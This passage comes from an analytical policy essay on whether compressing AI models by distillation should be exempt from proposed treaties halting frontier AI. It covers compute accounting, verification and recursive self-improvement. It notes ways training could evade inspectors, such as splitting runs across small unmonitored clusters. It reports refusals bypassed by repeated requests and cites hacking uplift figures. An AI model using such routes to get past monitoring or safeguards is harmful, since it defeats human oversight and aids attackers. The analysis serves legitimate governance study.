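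The full count has the opposite fault. It would add R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the totals for both its 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter students, although the smaller one is far less capable. Under Aguirre's rule, a student's training compute is always higher than its teacher's, even when its scores are much lower. A company with a model just below the cap might be unable to distil it into a weaker one without exceeding the cap, which is hard to justify if the cap exists to stop capability from growing.

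The total would also be harder to check. Inspectors in a data centre can measure the computation on its chips, but not the computation used to train a teacher years earlier in another country. A developer who distils a closed model through its public interface may not know the teacher's training compute. Aguirre proposes lighter liability for models well below the cap, but a developer who seeks it on those grounds must supply a credible estimate of the total, which would be difficult without knowing the teacher's compute.

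Aguirre's rule traces computation back only to the point where a human significantly changed the input. Someone who paid editors to rewrite a teacher model's answers might therefore be able to leave the teacher's computation out of the total, depending on how much rewriting counts as significant. Without this limit, the total would be absurdly large, because AI systems have contributed to much of the text now on the internet.

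### Doing distillation and improving it

A developer who compresses a model with Hinton and colleagues' 2015 method is training but not doing research, so the FLOP limits apply. Agarwal and colleagues were doing research when they developed on-policy distillation. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts certain kinds of research, however little compute the experiments use.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if they would increase capability or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines those methods to include data generation, data curation, training algorithms and post-training, but not prompting or anything else that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged. A better way to get worked examples from a teacher model is a form of data generation, and a better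 way to score the student's answers is a training algorithm. Because compression is meant to make models cheaper to use, this wording would restrict nearly all research into improving it.

It would probably restrict research into quantization and pruning for the same reason, although a ban on AI-trained AI would probably leave both alone.

The paper's version is narrower. It restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI if they would significantly increase capability "toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". Making models cheaper to deploy or use is no longer a reason to restrict a technique. It would probably be legal to study a method that only made student models run faster.

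A method that made students much cheaper to train might not be. A tenfold saving, like the one reported for Alibaba's on-policy distillation, could well count as dramatic. The answer depends partly on whether "such systems" means any general-purpose AI or only systems approaching superintelligence, and the wording allows either reading.

The commentary points towards the stricter reading. Scher and colleagues write there that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", including advances in post-training and in the algorithms that run finished models. They argue that more efficient methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which gradually makes FLOP limits less effective. A researcher working on better compression would be unwise to rely only on the article's narrower wording.

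The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or banned. The draft also encourages research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. Research on distilling a translation model, such as the 1.8-billion-parameter one in the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report*, would therefore be more likely to be allowed than research on distilling a general assistant.

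An exemption for making compressed models would not automatically cover research into better ways of making them. Premise 2 is also weaker for that research. A finished student model may add nothing to the capability frontier, but a new distillation method can help train frontier models too. Developers already use distillation this way when they merge several specialist models into one flagship.

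### Rules about who does the improving

*A Narrow Path* treats distillation very differently because its condition against AIs improving other AIs applies regardless of size. A distillation run of 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which MIRI's inspectors would never see, would break this condition if an AI wrote the training examples, but not if the same model trained on the same amount of human-written text.

The condition's main purpose is to keep improvement slow and supervised. A single compression does not threaten this if the student remains weaker than its teacher, because the next round would start from a worse model. An exemption would therefore fit this purpose as long as premise 1 holds.

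But Premise 2 leaves out another purpose of the condition, which is to stop a determined group from using AI to break through limits on AI development. Distillation is well suited to that, because a group without the chips for a large training run could use a strong model's outputs to give a small model abilities that the limits would otherwise have kept out of reach. The limits would then have failed to hold the group back, even though the world's best AI was no better than before.

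Such a rule could instead depend on how much control people have. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that a group of international scientists suggested a "red line" in 2024 that would require people to explicitly approve, and help with, any improvement an AI system makes to itself or to another. Engineers who choose the teacher, collect its answers and start the training run would seem to meet this requirement easily, so compression distillation would hardly need an exemption.

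The same engineers could also approve a run in which a model helps train a more capable successor. The red line is therefore mainly about control over the process and would allow growth that the MIRI draft prohibits. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also acknowledges that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. For example, an engineer might give an AI agent standing permission to distil a new small model whenever a larger one is ready. A human would have approved the arrangement but might know little about any particular run.

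### Growth, verification and spread

The MIRI draft gives premise 2 its best support. Its stated aim is to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, also seeks to preserve the benefits of AI that stays well clear of superintelligence. Companies could keep serving existing models, and people could keep the open-weight models they have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also help against misuse, but their main concern is that misaligned AI could take over. Their export restrictions cover chips and chip-making equipment, and they mention cutting non-member countries off from AI models only as a possible further step.

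This tolerance depends on how dangerous existing models are. Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that running the models of August 2025 could contribute much to creating superintelligence. They write that if somebody trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A smaller copy of that model would be harder to control because it could run on more kinds of hardware. Premise 2 could therefore be true of the agreement if states had adopted it in 2025, but false if they adopt it after more dangerous models exist.

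Besides stopping growth, the draft aims to let countries verify that their rivals are complying. Distillation makes this harder. When a teacher model writes examples, its chips do the same work as when it answers customers, which the draft permits. The student can then train on a small cluster outside the monitored facilities. Inspectors might see nothing unusual at either stage, even if the developer meant the student to be an improved model rather than a compressed one. An exemption would not create this weakness, since the draft already leaves small runs unmonitored, but exempting larger runs would require a way to distinguish compression from improvement.

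Aguirre's proposal covers more of what happens after training. Under his safety tiers, a system that is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need, before deployment, independent audits and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm is low enough). The same requirements would apply to a compressed student with those traits, even if its teacher had already been approved and the student had no new capabilities.

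He would also limit the speed at which an AI system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second. Compression weakens this limit because a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters can produce about ten times as many tokens per second under the same limit. If it keeps most of the teacher's skill, it can do far more work without gaining new abilities. Keep the Future Human also describes licences that would allow a chip's users only a set amount of training or running time before they need new permission, so an authority could turn a model off by withholding the licence. These licences would be harder to enforce on a student small enough to run on ordinary hardware without such controls.

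Some policy plans address the spread of AI capability without proposing a halt. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress and several federal agencies help companies counter "adversarial distillation" of American models. It separately recommends preparing for international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research. IFP therefore treats distillation as a problem because of who obtains the capability, whether or not the capability is new.

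A draft treaty for a global cap on computing power would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Countries would also have to plan how to stop the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by withdrawing access to its interface. Premise 2 is false of this proposal, because the treaty would forbid people to have or pass on some existing models, including R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

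The treaty bases its cap on the computation "required to develop" a system, which leaves the status of R1's students uncertain. If only the last training run counts, people could legally keep a 7-billion-parameter student that imitates a teacher they were forbidden to own. If the teacher's training counts too, the student would also be illegal. Above a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, the treaty also requires developers to show they have appropriate safeguards. If only the distillation run counts, a 32-billion-parameter student would be below that threshold after one pass through 4 billion tokens and above it after two.

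## Whether cheaper copies speed up frontier research

Premise 3 of the argument for an exemption is that making existing capability cheaper does not itself cause growth. But a student that can do nothing new could still help a laboratory build a more capable model. The laboratory could run many copies of it as researchers, use it to produce training material for a larger model, or train it further until it overtakes its teacher.

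### More researchers on the same chips

A student model that needs a tenth as much compute to run as its teacher lets a laboratory run ten times as many copies on the same chips. The extra copies speed up research only if they can do useful work and the laboratory is short of research labour.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a formula that can compare many weak AI researchers with a few strong ones. The effective number of researchers is

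N = K · C^γ,

where K is the quantity of AI researchers, C is their capability and γ sets how much capability counts relative to numbers. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and set C equal to e^ECI. Research from 2023 implies a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra ECI point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. On those figures, ten copies of a student would match one copy of its teacher even if the student scored 8 to 15 points lower.

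The formula probably overstates the value of weak models, because extra copies cannot make up for a skill that none of them has. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. With γ at 0.15, eleven copies of the older model would equal one copy of the newer one. Yet when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not established that AI sped up engineering work at all.

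Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. A cheaper robot with the same reach would clear those branches sooner but get no further up the tree. The Decoder describes a test of such optimisation by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model, after people had already made the training 33 times faster. The models made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% improvement. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Cheap copies could take over some of this trial and error if they can recognise a promising idea.

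A student model that is too weak for research today may soon be capable enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. The success rate of AI systems rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Distillation could pass such skills to cheaper models soon after a flagship model acquires them.

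Even capable copies would need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. Cheaper copies can propose more experiments, but each experiment still costs as much to run. When computing limits the number of experiments, choosing the right ones matters more, which favours a strong model over many weak ones. Research on how far labour can replace experimental computing has been inconclusive.

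The economists' model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a student did research as well as its teacher at a tenth of the price, and running AI researchers made up a steady 10 per cent of a laboratory's research spending. The laboratory could then run ten times as many AI researchers for the same money, which would multiply its total research effort by 10^0.1, an increase of about 26 per cent. If the share were 30 per cent, research effort would roughly double. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the real share, though OpenAI reported that the part of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

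People can also limit how fast research goes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the slow step at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. By Amdahl's law, if review takes a fifth of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the project only fivefold. Cheaper copies would mostly lengthen the queue for review, unless AI systems could do the reviewing too.

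OpenAI's researchers may care more about a model's capability than its price. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily AI spending. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, with the sharpest increase starting in late July. Willison guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the surge came from a more capable model, and there is no sign that a price cut caused it.

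### Cheaper attempts and training data

Cheaper attempts could let a laboratory do more reinforcement learning for the same money, but only if the saving applies to the model it wants to improve. A large model normally learns from its own attempts, and having a small student model does not make those cheaper.

The student can still write problems, check answers or produce worked solutions for the larger model to train on. At the earlier example's prices of $1 for the teacher and $0.05 for the student, a million correct solutions would cost about $1.67 million from the teacher and $250,000 from the student. The student's solutions are useful only if a reliable checker can pick out the correct ones and the larger model can learn from them. It may not learn much, because it can already solve most problems that a weaker student can.

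A large percentage saving can be little money. DeepSeek spent only about $10,000 creating the examples for R1 and its students, so a student that produced them for a tenth of the price would have saved the company about $9,000.

Data could become a more serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of pre-training text and post-training data on which laboratories spend large sums. They think filtering may give only a one-time boost, while AI systems could help produce post-training data and design new tasks for reinforcement learning. If frontier models lack such data and tasks, cheap student models would help more than they did in DeepSeek's case, particularly in subjects where software can check the answers.

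### Training the student further

A small student takes less computation to train as well as to run. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth as much computation per token as one with 70 billion, so the same amount of computation allows about ten times as much further training or ten times as many experiments. But the student advances the frontier only if it eventually outperforms the best existing model, or if the developer learns something from it that also works for larger models.

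There is little evidence of students overtaking their teachers in this way. Further reinforcement learning brought one student distilled from R1 almost level with R1 in competition mathematics, but not clearly beyond it. Longer training runs may do better.

Another weakness of using a small student as a test model is that experiments on it could miss methods that help mainly in large training runs. Some methods evidently do, because Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others that puts the yearly improvement in pre-training efficiency at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier. The student would still be useful for finding programming errors and rejecting ideas that fail at any size.

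### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of a task under close direction, but it is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

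Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But they measure who does the work, not how quickly it advances. Anthropic compiled them from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They also do not separate small distilled models from large ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

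Anthropic's monitoring figures also suggest that human attention need not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Its automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. But judging whether a research result is correct and important is probably harder to automate than looking for dangerous behaviour.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether research of this kind could keep AI progress speeding up even if human labour, training computation and other outside inputs stopped growing. They estimate that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, and that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. On these estimates, progress would keep speeding up if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

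The economists estimate that the figure for the recent past is about 9 per cent per ECI point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and they spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The economists think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, then about 0.35 per cent, and so on until the feedback fades, for a total of a little more than twice the original gain.

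In the example above, ten times as many AI researchers raised research effort by 26 per cent. If a cheaper student made that increase possible and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the gain would eventually equal about two and a half months of ordinary progress, or about six months with feedback. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that cheaper copies have no effect on growth. It is more defensible as a claim that one round of compression will not start a runaway process.

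That narrower claim could also become false. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return on each ECI point has been rising. If it passes 15 per cent, a modest boost from cheaper copies could lead to successive gains that do not shrink. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Shrinking clusters

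MIRI argues that steady progress could defeat a halt even without a runaway process, and uses this to justify restricting research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues cite historical estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by the same factor each year to stay equally sure that nobody is secretly training a model of that capability.

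Scher and colleagues' draft allows 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If that limit had to fall threefold a year, it would be about five chips after one year, less than one after three, and about a fifteenth of a chip after five. They conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try.

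The result depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve each year. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit for a training run. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of this rate, and the table shows how long the same chips would need after five years of improvement at each one.

| Annual fall in computation | What the estimate covers | Fall over five years | Time needed on 16 H100s |
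|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 8-fold | 3 months |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at the frontier | 98-fold | 7 days |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 243-fold | 3 days |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 525-fold | 1.4 days |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 100,000-fold | 10 minutes |

The lower rates matter because someone training in secret would probably have to work at a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training computation. If real algorithms behaved even partly like that, a cap on computation would remain effective for longer than the threefold rate suggests.

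Average rates of progress can also be too reassuring, because they hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They worry especially about future methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or of computation when a model is run, because these could arrive with little warning.

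Chips also do not need to be in one place. A MIRI research summary describes a simulation in which many linked clusters, each too small to trigger monitoring, trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP on less than $4 billion of hardware. If the hardware cost fell in proportion to the computation, a 243-fold improvement would reduce it to about $16 million.

### How much of the fall comes from distillation

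None of the estimates in the table isolates distillation's share. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, so it would mostly exclude the reasoning distillation that spread after R1. The estimates for all stages of development also include other advances, such as better reinforcement learning, so the gap between them and the threefold figure doesn't measure distillation's contribution.

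Distillation's share of annual progress could make a large difference to a halt. If it accounted for a fifth of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, removing it would reduce the five-year factor from 243 to 81. If it accounted for half, the factor would fall to about 16. In both cases other research would still shrink the clusters needed, so banning distillation alone would only delay the problem.

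Distillation can also suddenly reduce the computation a developer needs. A developer who already has R1 and a pre-trained 32-billion-parameter model can train that model on one pass through R1's examples with about 5,000 times less computation than training R1 took, although the resulting model is weaker than R1. At the threefold rate, a 5,000-fold reduction would take nearly eight years.

Whether such gains would stop if teachers stopped improving depends on the kind of gain. A student that only copies a fixed teacher can approach the teacher's level, but then has little left to learn from it. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar temporary spurts, in which progress slows as one part of a system nears its limit. For example, if pre-training and distillation each took half of a project's computation, eliminating the computation used for distillation would halve the total, and further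 improvements to distillation could not reduce it any more.

The cost of reaching the teacher's level could keep falling for longer. Researchers might find ways to teach the same skills with fewer examples or to a smaller student, as on-policy distillation seems to have done. We can't tell from historical rates how long this would last, because teachers were improving throughout the period. Teachers might also keep improving during a halt on large training runs. A developer could still train a student further on problems whose answers can be checked exactly and use it as the next teacher, or merge several specialists into one model, in runs small enough to stay under the limits.

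These possibilities make it hard to judge when a halt would still work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could become unable to restrain AI as AI hardware spreads, algorithms improve and catastrophically dangerous models are released. Barnett argues that governments might not recognise the point of no return and should act cautiously before reaching it. MIRI's summary of the paper gives the ability to automate AI research as an example of a dangerous capability. Even if a small student with that ability were no better at research than its teacher, it would be especially hard to control if its developer published the parameters, because it could do research on chips that nobody was monitoring.

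## Whether the spread of cheap capability is itself a danger

A government could accept that compression never creates a new ability and still want to ban it, because a small copy gives more people access to an existing ability. Premise 4 is that this wider access does too little harm to justify a ban. The premise is easy to believe for translation, but much less so for breaking into computers or growing a pathogen.

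### Abilities that are tolerable only in few hands

Suppose a model can help someone build a weapon, and each person with unguarded access to it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year. (The figure is invented.) If n people have such access and act independently, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

Suppose each person with access to a model independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 0.5 per cent with 5 people, 63 per cent with 1,000, and almost 100 per cent with 10,000. The risk rises because more people have access, even though the model is no more capable and each person is no more likely to misuse it.

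How much this matters depends on the damage one misuse can do. At the same rate, about ten of 10,000 people would use a model to write fraudulent emails in a year, and banks already cope with far more fraud than that. But a single engineered epidemic could do irreparable harm. The objection to premise 4 is therefore strongest for abilities that could do such harm the first time anyone misuses them.

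Compression gives more people access partly by lowering the price. Prices were already falling quickly. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, reports that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. These are advertised prices, and distillation is only one possible reason for the difference.

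A smaller model also needs less hardware, so more people can run it privately, without a provider's filters and account checks. If the developer has published the parameters, it cannot recall them when someone later discovers a dangerous use. The model's trained refusals remain, but they may not be much of an obstacle. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

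### Leaders gain too, unless they have to stop

Cheaper AI also helps the companies that already have the best models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model of training:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Here i is the money a developer spends on computation, fₕ converts that money into a number of operations, and fₐ converts those operations into performance, p. Better chips raise fₕ and better algorithms raise fₐ. Either improvement lets a developer reach a given performance for less money, which the researchers call the access effect, or get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

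The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over time, ordinary firms and eventually individuals can afford to train abilities that were once limited to the largest companies. By then, however, the performance effect has given the largest companies better models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers who spend the most will usually discover dangerous abilities first and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones.

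This is only partly reassuring about distillation. Competitors can copy the world's best model, but the company that owns it has no better model to copy. Ordinary compression therefore mostly widens access to existing capability. The leading company gets cheaper copies of its own model and can run more of them, but it does not get a better model.

A halt would remove most of the remaining reassurance that leaders will stay ahead of followers. Suppose a leader spends 100 times as much on training as a follower, and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The follower needs a little over four years to reach the leader's present level. The leader would normally have improved by then, but if a halt froze the leader and still let the follower train, the follower would catch up. Distillation could shorten the wait, because the follower could train on the leader's outputs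 instead of rediscovering everything.

Pilz and colleagues describe the same convergence when performance approaches a natural ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits. Leaders may then have little or no advantage in quality, and safety depends more on whether the ability favours attackers or defenders. Leaders could still use their greater computing power to run more copies for defence. That might help find software faults, but it is less clear how it would help against a disease.

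### How far open models trail closed ones

The time between a closed model's release and the arrival of a comparable open one gives a rough idea of how long an ability stays limited to a few developers. Epoch AI measured this gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its capabilities index, the ECI. It compared the day's best open-weight model with earlier closed models to find the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random selections of the benchmark results. An open model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

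AISI looked only at hacking. One of its tests consists of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Another test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which a model must attack in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026.

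Other groups have measured the gap in cyber skill differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI in October 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that ranked 291 tasks by how long they take a person.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag of open models |
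|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |

The general lag would be six months instead of four if Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The general gap had widened slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. But the gap AISI measured in hacking had narrowed from an earlier lag of 6–10 months, which it found for open models released between January and September 2025.

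The gap may be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI points out that closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

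A steady average lag can also hide a large gap in a particular skill. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American models at exploiting faults in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with that work.

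None of these figures measures how much of the spread comes from distillation. An open-weight model may be as large as its closed rival and get most of its ability from its developer's own training. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up with American ones. The lags show how quickly abilities spread by all routes combined, and a ban on compression would close only one of them.

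### What fits on a gaming card

Compression matters more directly to the question of what people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a single top gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The limit is the card's memory of about 29.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch AI's assumptions for a model stored at about 4 bits per parameter amount to

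memory needed ≈ 0.5 × N + 8.6,

where N is the number of parameters in billions and the 8.6 covers the text the model is working on and other software. The largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters.

R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need roughly a dozen such cards, while its distilled 32-billion-parameter student needs about 25 gibibytes and fits on one. In Epoch AI's data, the student scored 62 on a set of graduate-level science questions in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored about the same in September 2024, but the full o1 reached 75 that December.

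Averaged over many models, the lag was 7.4 months on those science questions, 7.3 on a broad test of knowledge and 6.3 on a composite index. It was 12.4 months when people compared answers and chose the one they preferred. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. It names distillation as one cause of the trend, along with better graphics cards and the growth of open-weight models.

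Long reasoning also takes up memory. The estimate allows for about 8,000 tokens of text, but some reasoning models averaged 20,000 per answer. Answers of that length would raise the memory needed for text from 6.6 to about 15 gibibytes and reduce the size of the largest model that fits to roughly 25 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student would no longer fit without further compression.

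The schedule comes from 2025 tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, and may not hold for hacking. If it did, a gaming card could run a model like Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027. But an attack that takes dozens of steps requires a model to keep track of a long task. Even GLM-5.2, which is much larger than the models a gaming card can run, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 of AISI's simulated attack before it stalled.

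### Signs of harm from cyber attacks

The strongest evidence that cheap models can help attackers comes from tests on security patches. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the fault it repairs and then target users who have not yet installed it, but this used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models, tested with their safeguards turned off, built fewer.

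An open-weight model has since done similar work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A criminal group could afford that price, and if it ran the model itself, no provider could close its account.

A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But security companies have a commercial reason to stress such threats, and the forum discussions don't show that anyone has used the model in an attack.

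Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes two polls with the survey company Ipsos, in June and September 2026, which found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is useful evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it covers only a few months. A poll would miss a small increase, and it would not count attacks on companies unless their customers heard about them. The period also began with the launch of Claude Fable 5, a closed model with safeguards, so the polls are weak evidence about what happens when an equally capable model is free to download.

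Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in reports of software faults after Mythos. The reports more likely come from defenders, since attackers tend to keep the faults they find secret. But more reports also mean more repairs that attackers can study before everyone has installed them.

### Written tests in biology

Biology tests give clearer evidence of models' skill than of the harm they cause. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Toner noted that the leading companies' own safety documents list helping amateurs carry out biological attacks among the severe risks their systems might soon pose.

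But a model can beat an expert on a set of questions without enabling a novice to do the expert's job. The risk of misuse depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with textbooks and a search engine. Measuring uplift requires people to do the work, some with the model and some without. A novice with an excellent protocol may still contaminate the cell culture or fail to obtain the materials. The scores show that good advice is available, but they don't measure how often a lack of advice is what stops an attacker.

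Some of the danger also comes from small specialist models, which can take little computation to train even without distillation. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could play a crucial part in designing biological weapons. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on one pass through DeepSeek's examples takes slightly more computation.

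### A copy is only as dangerous as its teacher

The simplest defence of premise 4 is that most teacher models have no ability worth hiding. A small translation model makes translation more widely available, and DistilBERT did the same for a better way of sorting and searching text. The defence is nearly complete for models like these, because even universal access to them would do little serious harm. Such models may also be most of what developers compress.

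The case for an exemption fails when the teacher model can do something dangerous, unless the student can't do it. Small students lose much of their teacher's skill on difficult tasks, so a small enough copy of a dangerous model might be safe. But an evaluator would have to test the dangerous skill itself, because distillation weakens some skills more than others. R1's smallest student lost far more in programming than in easier mathematics.

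Low prices make a weak student more useful for hacking than you would expect from its score. An attacker can run each attempted attack on a test machine and see at once whether it works, which is close to having a perfect checker, so they can make many attempts and keep the one that works. *A year to fix security*, a post on jyn's personal blog, describes the result as attacks that a computer can run in a loop with hardly any human involvement.

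Biology is different because checking a model's answer may require a laboratory, practical skill and weeks of waiting. Someone who can try only one protocol gains little from being able to generate twenty cheaply. Price isn't much of a barrier either, since a conversation with an expensive model costs little compared with the equipment. If a compressed copy is dangerous in biology, it is mainly because someone can run it without the original provider's safeguards.

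### When the same ability is already free

A distilled copy does little additional harm if everyone already has an equally capable model. Sokhansanj therefore wants CAISI to study whether open-weight models already provide the same uplift as distilled ones, before Congress considers stronger measures. For example, once Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, banning a small copy of an equally capable closed model would do little to stop attackers who can run GLM-5.3.

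The comparison has to take hardware into account. Jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters. By the memory formula above, it would need about six gaming cards, which would cost up to $15,000 at the 2025 price. A copy that kept the model's hacking skill and fit on one card would make that skill available to many more people, for whom it was not already free.

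This defence also fails for the first model to reach a dangerous level of capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building cyberattacks. A small, unguarded copy released the same week would have given people something that no free model offered. In biology, where one success might be enough, it would matter a great deal who published first.

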